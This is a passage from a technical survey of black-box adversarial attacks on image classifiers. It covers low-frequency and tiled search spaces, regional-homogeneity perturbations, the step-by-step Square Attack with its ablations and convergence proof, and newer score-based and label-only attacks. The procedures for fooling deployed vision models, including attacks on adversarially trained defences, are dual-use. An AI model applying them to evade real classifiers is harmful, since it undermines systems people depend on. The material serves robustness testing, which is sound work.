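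Two later label-only attacks also gained from smooth patterns. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, found that 70 to 90 waves per side worked best. With 75 per side and about 10,000 queries, perturbations were 37% shorter on ResNet-50 but only 15% shorter on Inception v3. Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics. In targeted attacks on Inception v3 with 15,000 queries, the success rate rose from 35% with ordinary noise to 70% with Perlin noise at the best frequency. At a quarter of that frequency, the success rate was only 25%, and the coarse patterns stopped making progress however many queries remained.

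In *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, Li, Ji and colleagues reduced the search space to between 1,500 and 4,000 dimensions, depending on the model. Their attack, PPBA, is a random search over the weights of the cosine waves. At each step it raises, lowers or keeps each weight, favouring choices that have lowered the loss before. The table gives their results on ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 5 and a limit of 2,000 queries. Each failure counts as 2,000 queries in the mean query counts.

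| Attack | Search space | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Full | 52.0% | 1,521 |
| NES | Random projection | 50.7% | 1,511 |
| NES | Low frequencies | 79.2% | 1,125 |
| Bandits | Full | 54.1% | 1,306 |
| Bandits | Tiles | 74.7% | 970 |
| Bandits | Low frequencies | 78.3% | 867 |
| PPBA | Low frequencies | 84.8% | 668 |

The random projection gave no benefit, as the formula predicts. Most of PPBA's advantage also comes from its search space. When Li, Ji and colleagues replaced its learned preferences with uniformly random steps, the attack still succeeded on 82.9% of images, using 790 queries on average.

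They also report that BIM, an attack with access to gradients, found perturbations about half as long when restricted to low frequencies, so its unrestricted search must have missed much shorter ones. The C&W comparison is a better guide to how much longer the restriction makes perturbations.

PPBA is now mainly of historical interest. Under an l-infinity budget of 0.05 on ResNet-50, it averaged 427 queries per successful attack, while the Square Attack averaged 74 in the test by Dashtbani and colleagues.

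### Coarse tiles

A simpler way to make neighbouring pixels change together, used by the Bandits attack, is to divide the image into square tiles and give every pixel in a tile the same change. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) expected neighbouring pixels to have similar gradients because they have similar values. To test this, they averaged the gradient over each tile for 5,000 ImageNet images and measured the cosine between the averaged and original gradients. The cosine stayed relatively high even for large tiles. This cosine is exactly √s, because averaging over tiles projects the gradient onto the tile space.

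Ilyas and colleagues also ran the attack with and without tiles. On Inception v3 with an l2 budget, tiles reduced the failure rate from 30.4% to 15.5%. The mean number of queries fell from 2,421 to 999 on the images that NES could also break. Under an l-infinity budget, the failure rate fell from 11.6% to 4.6% and that mean fell from 1,214 to 703.

Low frequencies beat tiles by 3.6 percentage points in the ResNet-50 table, but by only 0.9 points on VGG-16 and Inception v3. The low-frequency space also had the advantage of being smaller than the tile space, which had 7,500 dimensions. The choice between smooth waves and sharp-edged squares therefore seems to matter little. The two spaces also overlap considerably. For a random pattern of 8-by-8-pixel tiles, roughly 60% of the squared length lies in the 2,352-dimensional low-frequency space, and the rest is in the higher frequencies that sharp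 edges require.

### Principal components and learned spaces

An attacker can apply principal component analysis to ordinary images without querying the target. Bhagoji and colleagues did this in an early attempt to reduce the queries needed for each gradient estimate. The approach relies on the classifier being sensitive to the directions in which images vary most. It may not be, since overall brightness varies a lot between photographs and usually has little to do with what they show.

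The principal components of general photographs also offer little that the DCT does not. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) that the DCT closely approximates the transform that removes correlations between pixels, which is the one principal component analysis computes. The principal components of gradients, which Li, Xu and colleagues used in QEBA, are more useful because they show what a model responds to.

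Another option is to search over the codes of an autoencoder trained on images, as the attack AutoZOOM does. In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, AutoZOOM averaged 13,525 queries and their low-frequency NES averaged 17,558, but AutoZOOM's perturbations were almost four times as large. A larger perturbation makes the attack easier, so the lower query count is weak evidence that the autoencoder's space is better.

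Brunner instead added a small component of a substitute model's gradient to each random step, assuming that models trained for similar tasks have partly similar gradients. This raised the success rate from 35% to 49% with ordinary noise, and from 70% to 83% with Perlin noise, which is smooth. The gain was almost as large with Perlin noise, so the substitute must supply information that smoothness does not.

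### What local averaging does to a perturbation

Tiles and smooth waves both survive local averaging. Suppose one step in a network replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. An l-infinity attacker changes every pixel by +ε or −ε, so all the patterns below are equally large before averaging.

| Pattern of changes | Typical size after averaging |
|---|---|
| The same sign everywhere | ε |
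| One-pixel columns with random signs | 0.58ε |
| One-pixel columns with alternating signs | 0.33ε |
| An independent random sign at each pixel | 0.33ε |
| Alternating signs, like a chessboard | 0.11ε |

When a filter averages a 3×3 block of pixels, each changed by +ε or −ε, the effect depends on the pattern of signs. If all nine changes have the same sign, the average changes by the full ε. If the signs are random and independent, the changes largely cancel, and the average changes by a typical (root-mean-square) amount of ε/3. In a chessboard pattern, five changes have one sign and four have the other, so the average changes by ε/9. If the pattern consists of large tiles, each with a single sign, the average changes by the full ε inside a tile and can be smaller only near its edges.

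A perturbation is regionally homogeneous if its neighbouring elements have the same or nearly the same value. Such a perturbation can still contain high frequencies. A square patch is uniform inside, but its sharp edges need high-frequency waves. One-pixel-wide columns are uniform from top to bottom but can change at every pixel from left to right. If the columns' signs are random, only an eighth of the pattern's squared length lies in the 2,352-dimensional low-frequency space. For independent pixels, the fraction is one sixty-fourth.

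The example is limited because networks also compute differences between pixels. A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour removes a constant change and doubles one that alternates in sign. Homogeneous perturbations have an advantage only if the classifier relies more on local averages than on local differences.

### Regional homogeneity as an attack

In *Regional Homogeneity*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2019) began by using gradients to compute perturbations for an ordinary ResNet-152 and for an adversarially trained model, and comparing the two by eye. The ordinary model's perturbation looked like fine noise, while the adversarially trained model's was coarser, with neighbouring pixels more alike. They saw the same difference with other forms of adversarial training and on CT scans, and concluded that homogeneous perturbations should be effective against defended models.

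To produce such perturbations without access to the defended model, they trained a small network called a gradient transformer module. It takes the gradient g of an ordinary classifier and computes

$$\hat g = \mathrm{RN}(\mathrm{conv}(g)) + g$$

Here conv mixes the three colour channels at each pixel, and RN, the region norm, works on fixed regions of the image. By default, each region is a column one pixel wide. For a value xᵢ in region k, the region norm gives

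$$y_i = \gamma_k\,\frac{x_i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} + \beta_k$$

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the values in the region, and γ_k and β_k are learned. The perturbation is ε times the sign of ĝ. Every pixel in a region receives the same shift β_k, so when that shift is large enough, the whole region gets the same sign. In training, the classifier stays fixed while the module's parameters change to increase the classifier's loss on the perturbed images.

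The module tends to produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images, although the training objective doesn't require one. With K regions it has only 12 + 2K parameters, or 610 for an image 299 pixels wide. That is too few to fit a separate pattern to each of 5,000 training images, so it learns one that works reasonably well on most of them. Li, Bai and colleagues confirmed that the fixed part of the output then far outweighs the part that depends on the input gradient, but this didn't happen with only four training images. To get an exactly universal pattern, they feed the trained module zeros in place of a gradient. With the default regions, this pattern is constant down each column in each colour channel.

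They called these perturbations RHP and tested them against nine defences without querying the defended models. With ε at 16 out of 255 brightness levels, RHP raised the error rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The paper's reported improvement of "14.0%" over earlier attacks is also in percentage points. It is RHP's average lead over five other attacks, and the individual leads ranged from 9.58 to 19.2 points.

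The average hides large differences between defences. The table compares RHP with DIM, the strongest of the five on average, by how many percentage points each added to the error rate.

| Defence | DIM, ε = 16 | RHP, ε = 16 | DIM, ε = 32 | RHP, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising the input (HGD) | 11.9 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 57.5 |
| Training on ready-made adversarial examples (Inception-ResNet) | 10.8 | 24.6 | 19.6 | 57.0 |
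| Adversarial logit pairing | 15.5 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 39.4 |
| Adversarial training with fresh examples (PGD) | 1.84 | 2.40 | 7.70 | 25.8 |
| The same, with feature denoising | 1.34 | 2.38 | 8.22 | 24.5 |

At the smaller budget, RHP had almost no effect on the last two defences, although the coarse perturbations of such models had suggested the idea. A coarse pattern may well be the best way to attack them and still be too weak at ε = 16. The Square Attack, which also uses uniform patches, was similarly weak against the hardened ResNet-50 that Djilani and colleagues tested.

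An ablation on the Inception-ResNet defence suggests that much of RHP's strength comes from its shape. Giving each column a random sign, with no training, raised the error rate by 14.0 points, compared with 24.6 for RHP and 10.8 for DIM, which computes a separate perturbation for every image. Vertical, horizontal and slanted stripes and a grid all did about equally well.

RHP also transferred between tasks. Li, Bai and colleagues trained it against a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image, and tested it on Faster R-CNN, which finds objects and draws boxes around them. RHP lowered the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for this task, from 69.2 to 31.6, while DIM lowered it to 36.2. Li, Bai and colleagues suggest that homogeneous patterns disrupt the early layers, which respond to simple textures and are similar across vision models. This is plausible,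 but they did not test random stripes on the detector, so we can't tell whether the drop came from the training or from the shape of the pattern.

### Photographs or networks?

Smooth and uniform patterns might work because of what photographs contain or because of how networks process their inputs. If the cause is the network, the same search space should suit any data that a similar network classifies, but if it is the content of photographs, a tester has to choose a new space for each kind of data.

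Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues separated the influence of the data from that of the architecture by changing only the data. They first measured the shortest adversarial perturbation within narrow bands of frequencies. On ImageNet and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it was shorter at low frequencies than at high ones. They then reversed the order of the frequencies in every training image and trained the networks again. The short perturbations moved to the high frequencies along with the image content. The data clearly had the larger influence, though the architecture may still have some, because the new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one.

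The same dependence on data appeared in a fully connected network, which has no local filters and no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Its inputs were lists of 100 numbers, and the class depended on a single randomly chosen direction. The median distance to the decision boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 12.4 with that direction excluded.

CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, is the main exception to the preference for low frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that a network trained on it was roughly equally sensitive to all frequencies. When they removed the high frequencies from the training images, the network became insensitive to those frequencies and still labelled about 90% of test images correctly. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues found that high-frequency attacks worked better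 than low-frequency ones on ordinary CIFAR-10 models, while ImageNet models were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies. They saw similar behaviour across architectures, which again suggests that the sensitivity depends on the data.

Resolution may explain part of the exception. The highest-frequency wave in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image completes 16 cycles across, compared with 112 in a 224-pixel ImageNet image. CIFAR-10's whole frequency range therefore matches the lowest seventh of ImageNet's, close to the lowest eighth that Guo and colleagues found best. But Maiya and colleagues report similar behaviour at other image sizes, so resolution is unlikely to be the full explanation.

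There is also evidence that architecture matters, though not by favouring low frequencies. Experiments in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) link a bias towards high-frequency features to filters that cover only a few pixels, which can't respond to just a narrow range of frequencies. Vision transformers, which are not built from such filters, showed much less of the bias but were about as easy to attack. If small filters make classifiers more sensitive to high frequencies, they can't explain why low-frequency searches succeed on ImageNet.

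Architectures also have more specific preferences. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) tested convolutional networks on very simple two-class problems that differed only in the direction separating the classes. Some networks performed poorly on certain directions, and each architecture had its own preferred directions. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise concludes that the frequencies of a perturbation depend on both the dataset and the model. For choosing a search space, the frequency-reversal experiment deserves the most weight because it changed the data directly and the sensitive directions changed accordingly.

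Adversarial training also changes the directions to which a model is sensitive. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that on ImageNet it lengthened the shortest adversarial perturbations most at high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues found that it shifted the sensitivity of CIFAR-10 models towards low frequencies and concentrated that of ImageNet models further at low frequencies. These findings fit the coarse perturbations that Li, Bai and colleagues saw on hardened models. The change should also increase the share of the gradient that lies in a low-frequency search space. But adversarial training made ImageNet models more robust at every frequency, which means the decision boundary is further away. Even a well-aligned search may therefore need many queries or fail to find an adversarial example within the query budget.

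## Running a random search with square patches

At each step of its random search, the Square Attack proposes a new uniform colour for one square, which can lie anywhere in the image. It does not fix a grid of tiles or a set of waves in advance. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed one version for l-infinity budgets and another for l2 budgets.

### One step of the l-infinity attack

The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe it adds either +ε or −ε to every pixel, choosing the sign at random for each of the three colour channels. The striped image is the first query, and if it changes the label the attack is over. Otherwise the attack repeats these steps:

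1. Look up the side length h of the next square in a fixed schedule.
2. Choose the square's position at random, with every position inside the image equally likely.
3. Choose a random sign for each colour channel, and add +2ε or −2ε to that channel throughout the square.
4. Project the result onto the allowed set by clipping every value so that it lies within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
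5. Query the classifier, and keep the new image only if its loss is lower than the lowest so far.

The schedule sets p, the fraction of the image's pixels that the square covers. For an image of w by w pixels, the square's side h is √(p·w²), rounded to the nearest whole number. Andriushchenko and colleagues start with p = 0.05. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the square should cover about 2,509 of them, which gives a side of 50. Such a square fits in 175 positions along each axis, or 30,625 in all. With eight combinations of signs for the three channels, the attack chooses among 245,000 proposals.

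Suppose ε is 0.05, the attack draws a minus sign for red, and a pixel's original red value is 0.50. If its stripe raised it to 0.55, subtracting 0.10 brings it to 0.45. If its stripe lowered it to 0.45, subtracting 0.10 gives 0.35, and clipping returns it to 0.45. Either way, its red value is now ε below the original, as it is for every other pixel in the square. On a freshly striped image, about half of the square's 7,500 values change.

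Later squares can overwrite earlier ones, so the attack can correct a poor choice. SimBA, an older attack, only adds steps that are perpendicular to one another, so it cannot undo a step and stops improving once it has used up the budget.

After 10 iterations the schedule halves p to 0.025. The square should then cover about 1,254 pixels, so its side is 35 pixels. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the full schedule for this image size is as follows.

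| After iteration | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the square | 50 | 35 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Large squares can lower the loss quickly at the start, and small ones refine the result. On ResNet-50 the median attack takes 11 queries, so for half the images the search ends by about the time p is first halved. The starting value of p matters little on this model. For every value tested between 0.0125 and 0.4, the attack succeeded on all the images with a mean below 140 queries.

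The attack rescales its whole schedule to fit the query limit. With a limit of 1,000, the first halving comes after one iteration instead of ten. A tester who lowers the limit therefore runs a somewhat different search, and can't infer its result from the first 1,000 queries of a longer run.

In targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replace the margin with the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the classifier's confidence in the chosen class rises. They found the margin inefficient and suspect this is because the strongest competing class keeps changing during the attack, so successive changes to the image work against one another.

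### Moving an l2 budget between windows

An l2 budget is harder to work with, because a change in one part of the image leaves less for the rest. The l2 version starts with a 5 by 5 grid of patterned tiles, scaled so that the whole perturbation has l2 norm ε. At each iteration it picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed budget in the other.

When the windows don't overlap, the squared lengths of the perturbation in each window add up. Suppose that in one colour channel the perturbation has length 0.4 in the donor and 0.3 in the receiver. After the transfer, it has length 0 in the donor and √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5 in the receiver. The attack also uses any budget that earlier clipping left unused, which brings the total length back to exactly ε before the next clipping.

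Inside the receiver, the new perturbation combines the old one with a pattern that has two peaks of opposite sign and fades with distance from each. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this shape because l2 perturbations tend to be concentrated in a few parts of the image.

### Why a square?

The argument for squares starts from the first layer of a convolutional network. A 3 by 3 filter slides across the image and computes a weighted sum of the nine pixels beneath it. If the attacker changes some of those pixels by at most ε, the sum changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights on the changed pixels. This bound is largest where all nine pixels have changed.

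Suppose the attacker may change 25 pixels. A 3 by 3 filter fits entirely inside a 5 by 5 square in nine positions. It fits in none inside a 1 by 25 strip, and in six inside a 3 by 8 rectangle with one pixel left over. In general, an a by b rectangle contains (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) positions for an s by s filter, provided neither side is shorter than s. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the nearest shape to it contains the most positions.

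The proof maximises the number of places where the upper bound on the first layer's change is highest, which falls short of maximising the actual change, let alone the change in the loss. The actual change reaches the bound only if the signs of the pixel changes match the signs of the filter's weights, and a square with a single sign can't do that for a filter that computes differences between pixels. The argument therefore supports changing neighbouring pixels, but gives no reason to change them all in the same direction.

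The shape also matters less for large patches. A 3 by 3 filter fits in 2,304 positions inside a 50 by 50 square and 2,254 inside a 25 by 100 rectangle of the same area. A square has many more positions only when the alternative is nearly as thin as the filter.

The attack also works on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which has no small sliding filters. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) reports that it succeeded on 99.9% of images. So small filters can't be the whole reason that squares work.

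### Separating locality from equal signs

The pixels in a square patch are neighbours, and they change in the same direction. In an ablation on ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied these two properties separately, while changing the same number of pixels per step and starting from the same stripes. "Shared signs" means one sign per colour channel. The table gives the mean number of queries, with the median in brackets.

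| Pixels changed in each step | Independent signs | Shared signs |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered over the image | 401 (48) | 339 (53) |
| In a square | 153 (15) | 73 (11) |

Every variant broke all the images, so the means cover the same images and can be compared directly. Grouping the pixels into a square cuts the mean by a factor of 2.6 when the signs are independent and 4.6 when they are shared. Sharing signs cuts the mean by only 15% when the pixels are scattered, and slightly worsens the median, but it halves the mean for a square. Most of the benefit of sharing signs therefore depends on the pixels being close together, as one would expect if nearby pixels tend to have similar gradients.

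This can be made more precise. Let g₁, …, gₙ be the gradient's entries in one colour channel of the square. A patch with one sign has a slope proportional to the size of their sum, while a patch with independent signs has a typical slope proportional to the square root of the sum of their squares. If the entries average zero over many images and ρ is the average correlation between two of them, then

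$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(g_1 + \dots + g_n)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[g_1^2 + \dots + g_n^2\right]} = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

In a square of side 50, n is 2,500. If all the entries were equal, ρ would be 1 and the patch with one sign would have a slope 50 times as large. Andriushchenko and colleagues analyse essentially this case to explain why equal signs help. But the measured saving is only about twofold, so real gradients must be far from constant across a patch.

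*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the 2% of gradient entries with the largest magnitude, blocks of equal sign were on average only about one pixel long in convolutional networks and about two in vision transformers. Uniform patches can still work, because neighbouring gradients need to agree only slightly more often than chance if the patch adds up enough of them. Even with ρ at 0.01, the ratio is 26 and the slope is about five times as large.

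Giving every pixel in a square the same sign helps, but giving all three colour channels the same sign does not. When the channels shared one sign, so that each patch could only brighten or darken the image, the mean number of queries rose from 73 to 129, which is nearly as bad as giving every value its own sign.

Random rectangles averaged 93 queries, compared with 73 for squares, but the rectangles also varied in size. Andriushchenko and colleagues multiplied each side by an independent random number, which gave the intended area on average but made more than half of the rectangles less than half that area. The extra 20 queries could be due to the variation in size as much as to the shape.

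The stripes mainly help with easy images. Starting from random noise instead of vertical stripes raised the median number of queries from 11 to 26 and the mean from 73 to 91. Horizontal stripes gave a mean of 83. Chance doesn't explain the gap between horizontal and vertical stripes, since the mean varied by only about 2 between random seeds.

Squares account for only part of the attack's efficiency. Scattered changes with independent signs averaged 401 queries, while Bandits averaged 727 on the same model in the same paper. Presumably part of the gain comes from setting every value to +ε or −ε from the first query on, so that every query uses the full perturbation budget.

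For the l2 version, independent signs raised the mean number of queries from 616 to 1,050 and the failure rate from 0.7% to 3.3%. The starting pattern made little difference, with means between 616 and 696 queries. All of these results come from one ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so they may not hold for a model hardened against attacks.

### What the convergence result covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a version of the search converges. Suppose the loss L is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most H times the distance moved. Suppose also that the random updates average zero, that a constant C limits their average squared length, and that they overlap with every direction by at least some positive amount C̃ on average. Then, after T steps with step sizes γ/√T,

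$$\min_{t \le T}\ \mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(x_t)\|_2 \ \le\ \frac{2}{\gamma \tilde{C}\sqrt{T}}\left(L(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\,L(x_{T+1}) + \frac{\gamma^2 C H}{2}\right)$$

As the number of iterations T grows, the smallest expected gradient norm during the search approaches zero. The search therefore gets close to a point where no small change improves the loss, but that point may not be an adversarial example.

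The guarantee covers squares with independent signs, the variant that averaged 153 queries. It doesn't cover the actual attack, because a square with one sign can have zero slope even when the gradient isn't zero. Suppose the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 like a chessboard. Any 2 by 2 square contains two of each, so its slope is zero wherever the attacker puts it. (The paper's formula for this pattern, (−1)^{kl} at row k and column l, is wrong, because its values in a 2 by 2 square add up to 2. The correct formula is (−1)^{k+l}.) A square with an odd side has one value left over, so its slope isn't quite zero, but at side 35 it is only that of one pixel out of 1,225.

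The faster attack therefore lacks the guarantee. It loses sensitivity to finely alternating gradients but gets larger slopes on smooth ones, which helps with photographs but might hurt with other data. The theorem also doesn't account for the perturbation budget, and it requires a smooth loss, which networks with the common ReLU activation don't have. It suggests that the general approach is sound but can't be used to predict how many queries an attack will need.

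### The ImageNet results of 2020

When the attack was published, it outperformed competing attacks by a wide margin. The table gives the mean number of queries over successful attacks, with the failure rate in brackets, for an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. SignHunter flips the signs of smaller and smaller blocks, and DFO-CMA uses an evolutionary algorithm to colour fixed tiles.

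| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| DFO-CMA | 630 (0.8%) | 270 (0.0%) | 219 (0.1%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

The figures for older attacks depend a good deal on who ran them. Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed a bug in the Bandits code, which lowered the attack's failure rate on VGG-16 from the published 8.4% to 2.0%. When Dashtbani and colleagues later tested both attacks on ResNet-50, the Square Attack's mean number of queries was almost the same as in the table, but Bandits' was about 40% lower.

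The lead was smaller in targeted attacks on Inception v3, where the l-infinity version succeeded on every image with a mean of 4,584 queries, compared with 6,662 for DFO-CMA. The l2 version failed on 33.5% of images, more than Bandits (24.5%) or SimBA (25.5%). With a smaller l-infinity budget of 4/255, the untargeted attack succeeded on 99.7% of images against ResNet-50, with a mean of 652 queries.

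The Square Attack later became part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robustness. The other attacks in the set use gradients. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) also changes one region at a time, but uses regions derived from the image instead of squares.

### Changing the proposals or the optimiser

Researchers can change how a search proposes squares separately from the rule that decides what to do with the results. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) changes the rule, using several general-purpose optimisers to choose each square's side length, position and colours. The optimisers needed fewer queries and succeeded more often in this space than in the one they had searched before, so squares are useful even without the original accept-or-reject rule.

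In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) kept random search but changed the proposals. They call the choice of proposals the key ingredient of the method. Their attacks change only a small part of the image, but may change it by any amount. In one of them, the attacker may alter any k pixels. Each proposal replaces some of these pixels with others and gives the new ones random extreme colours. With 150 pixels, this attack succeeded on every image against VGG-16, using a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. So changing scattered pixels works well when the budget limits the number of pixels, although it is a poor choice for faint changes over the whole image.

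Croce and colleagues explain part of this success with a linear model. Suppose the input has d binary features and the attacker wants to flip k of them. Finding the k best features means estimating every weight, which takes about d queries. But the attacker may be content with any k features from among the m best. If each proposal swaps one feature, the expected number of queries is less than

$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k + 2}{m-k}$$

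With d = 150,528, k = 50 and m = 15,000, this is about 3,000 queries, or a fiftieth of d. Random search needs fewer queries here because it accepts good features instead of looking for the best ones.

A test with small patches compares proposals more directly, because Croce and colleagues moved the patch in the same way each time and changed only how they coloured it. The attacker could place a 20 by 20 patch anywhere on the image and fill it with any colours, within 10,000 queries. On ResNet-50, SignHunter's proposals succeeded on 75.3% of images and the Square Attack's on 78.5%. Patch-RS, a variant designed for patches, reached 79.5%. It starts from random squares instead of stripes and recolours single channels towards the end. An attack that estimated gradients instead of using random search succeeded on 40.6%.

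The gap between Patch-RS and the ordinary Square Attack was about the size of the variation between random seeds, though it was somewhat larger on VGG-16 (87.8% against 85.6%). For universal patches, which have to work on many images, the Square Attack's ordinary proposals did slightly better. Once the attacker uses squares, further refinements seem to bring only small gains. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) automates such refinements by learning the rules for choosing the squares' sizes, positions and colours, which Andriushchenko and colleagues had designed by hand.

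### Score-based attacks from 2025 and 2026

The Square Attack is still a strong baseline among attacks that use scores and no substitute model. Krone and colleagues compared it with RIBA, an attack inspired by reinforcement learning. For each image, RIBA maintains a probability distribution over perturbations and trains a small neural network to predict how well a perturbation will work. Between queries, it uses those predictions to adjust the distribution 120 times, which takes computing time but no further queries. RIBA therefore also learns from failed proposals, which the Square Attack discards.

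| Model and l-infinity budget | Square: mean | Square: median | RIBA: mean | RIBA: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 147 | 67 | 107 | 50 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, 0.05 | 221 | 31 | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 0.05 | 204 | 102 | 311 | 79 |

Both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images in every test. RIBA clearly won on CIFAR-10, but Krone and colleagues had tuned its settings on that same ResNet-18, while the Square Attack ran with its suggested settings. On ImageNet, the Square Attack had the lower mean on both models.

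Krone and colleagues argue that RIBA is better than the Square Attack on difficult images. For the hardest 5% on Inception v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and the Square Attack 2,779. But the transformer results suggest the opposite. RIBA has the lower median and the higher mean on transformers, so its slowest images must have taken more queries than the Square Attack's. Krone and colleagues also suggest that starting with stripes, which Andriushchenko and colleagues chose for convolutional networks, works poorly against transformers. The Square Attack's higher median on ViT-B/16 is consistent with this, but Krone and colleagues didn't test another start.

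RIBA also uses a small search space on ImageNet. It computes each perturbation at 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it, so on a 224-pixel image each value sets a block of about 7 by 7 pixels. Its results therefore show how well a different optimiser performs with coarse patterns, but don't suggest that a good optimiser makes such patterns unnecessary.

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) searches one pixel at a time instead of changing whole squares. It ranks the pixels by the size of a substitute model's gradient and works through them in order. At each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three channels and keeps the best one if it lowers the loss. This takes eight queries per pixel, so with a limit of 20,000 queries it can change at most 2,500 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, as many as the Square Attack recolours in a single query with its first square.

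On ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 4/255, GreedyPixel succeeded on 60.0% of images and averaged 13,152 queries. Its averages at different query limits are consistent only if each failure is counted as using the full limit, so successful attacks averaged about 8,600 queries. The Square Attack's figures at the same perturbation budget, 99.7% and 652 queries, come from a different paper that used its own images and model weights, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain.

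Wang and colleagues call GreedyPixel the strongest black-box attack to date, though they didn't test it against the Square Attack. As they argue, a search over blocks can't guarantee the best perturbation because it covers only some of the possible patterns. But an attacker with a limited number of queries needs to find any adversarial example, not the best one, and GreedyPixel's pixel-by-pixel search has far more patterns to get through. On CIFAR-10, where images have only 1,024 pixels, GreedyPixel succeeded every time with a mean of 1,997 queries. Its main advantage is that it changes few pixels. In one study, 30 participants judged 49 of 50 of its ImageNet examples indistinguishable from the originals.

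Perturbation sizes need careful comparison because the Square Attack always uses nearly all of the perturbation it is allowed. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares it with a general-purpose optimiser on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The Square Attack succeeded on all of them, while the optimiser succeeded less often on ImageNet but made smaller changes. The Square Attack's perturbations had average sizes of 9.76, 9.85 and 49.94, which suggests budgets of 10 and 50. These sizes therefore reflect the tester's choice of budget and are poor evidence of how small a perturbation the attack could have found.

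### Better starting points for label-only attacks

The Square Attack's accept-or-reject rule needs scores. An attacker who sees only labels can instead search for the direction, a pattern of plus and minus signs, that reaches the decision boundary with the smallest change per pixel. *ADBA*, by Wang, Zuo and colleagues, starts with a plus sign everywhere, flips two different blocks of signs to get two new patterns, and keeps the better one. To compare the patterns, the attack looks for a strength at which only one of them changes the label. This takes about four queries on average, far fewer than measuring each pattern's exact distance to the boundary.

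Liu and colleagues improved the starting pattern in an attack called DPAttack. They split the original image into small blocks, measure how much each frequency varies from block to block, and generate random noise with the same variation. They use the signs of that noise as the starting pattern, which takes no queries to compute. On ResNet-50, this pattern reached the boundary at an average change of 0.078 per pixel, compared with 0.32 to 0.36 for ordinary random noise and 0.354 for ADBA's uniform start. A pattern of random coloured squares also gave a good start, reaching the boundary at 0.091.

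With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and only 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 55.0% of images and ADBA on 22.5%. With 5,000 queries, both succeeded on all 200 test images, while HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21.0%. DPAttack needed a mean of 180 queries and a median of 39, and ADBA needed a mean of 249 and a median of 102. The Square Attack, which is score-based, needed a mean of 73 and a median of 11 on a ResNet-50 at the same perturbation budget. Its figures come from different tests, but they suggest that the best label-only attacks now need only a few times as many queries as a score-based one. This supports the view that label-only attacks have been slow mainly because they started so far from the original image.

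A good starting pattern helps little if the search then breaks it up. Liu and colleagues compared starting patterns on a vision transformer with a limit of 500 queries. When the search divided the image as ADBA does, their frequency-based pattern succeeded on 75.5% of images, the same as a pattern with a plus sign everywhere. When the search instead flipped whole runs of equal signs from the starting pattern, the frequency-based pattern's success rate rose to 85.5%. The uniform pattern's rate stayed at 75.5%, since a pattern with only one sign has no smaller runs to preserve.

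## Finding out why an attack failed on an image classifier

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, or because one exists but lies outside the search space. The attack may also have followed a misleading gradient, compared scores that the defender had altered, or run out of queries. Only the first of these explanations means that the classifier is robust, so a tester who reports a low success rate needs to know which one applies.

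### Large margins

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from the inputs. If the classifier is locally linear, tripling that distance requires about nine times as many queries, and beyond a certain distance the attack fails regardless of the number of queries.

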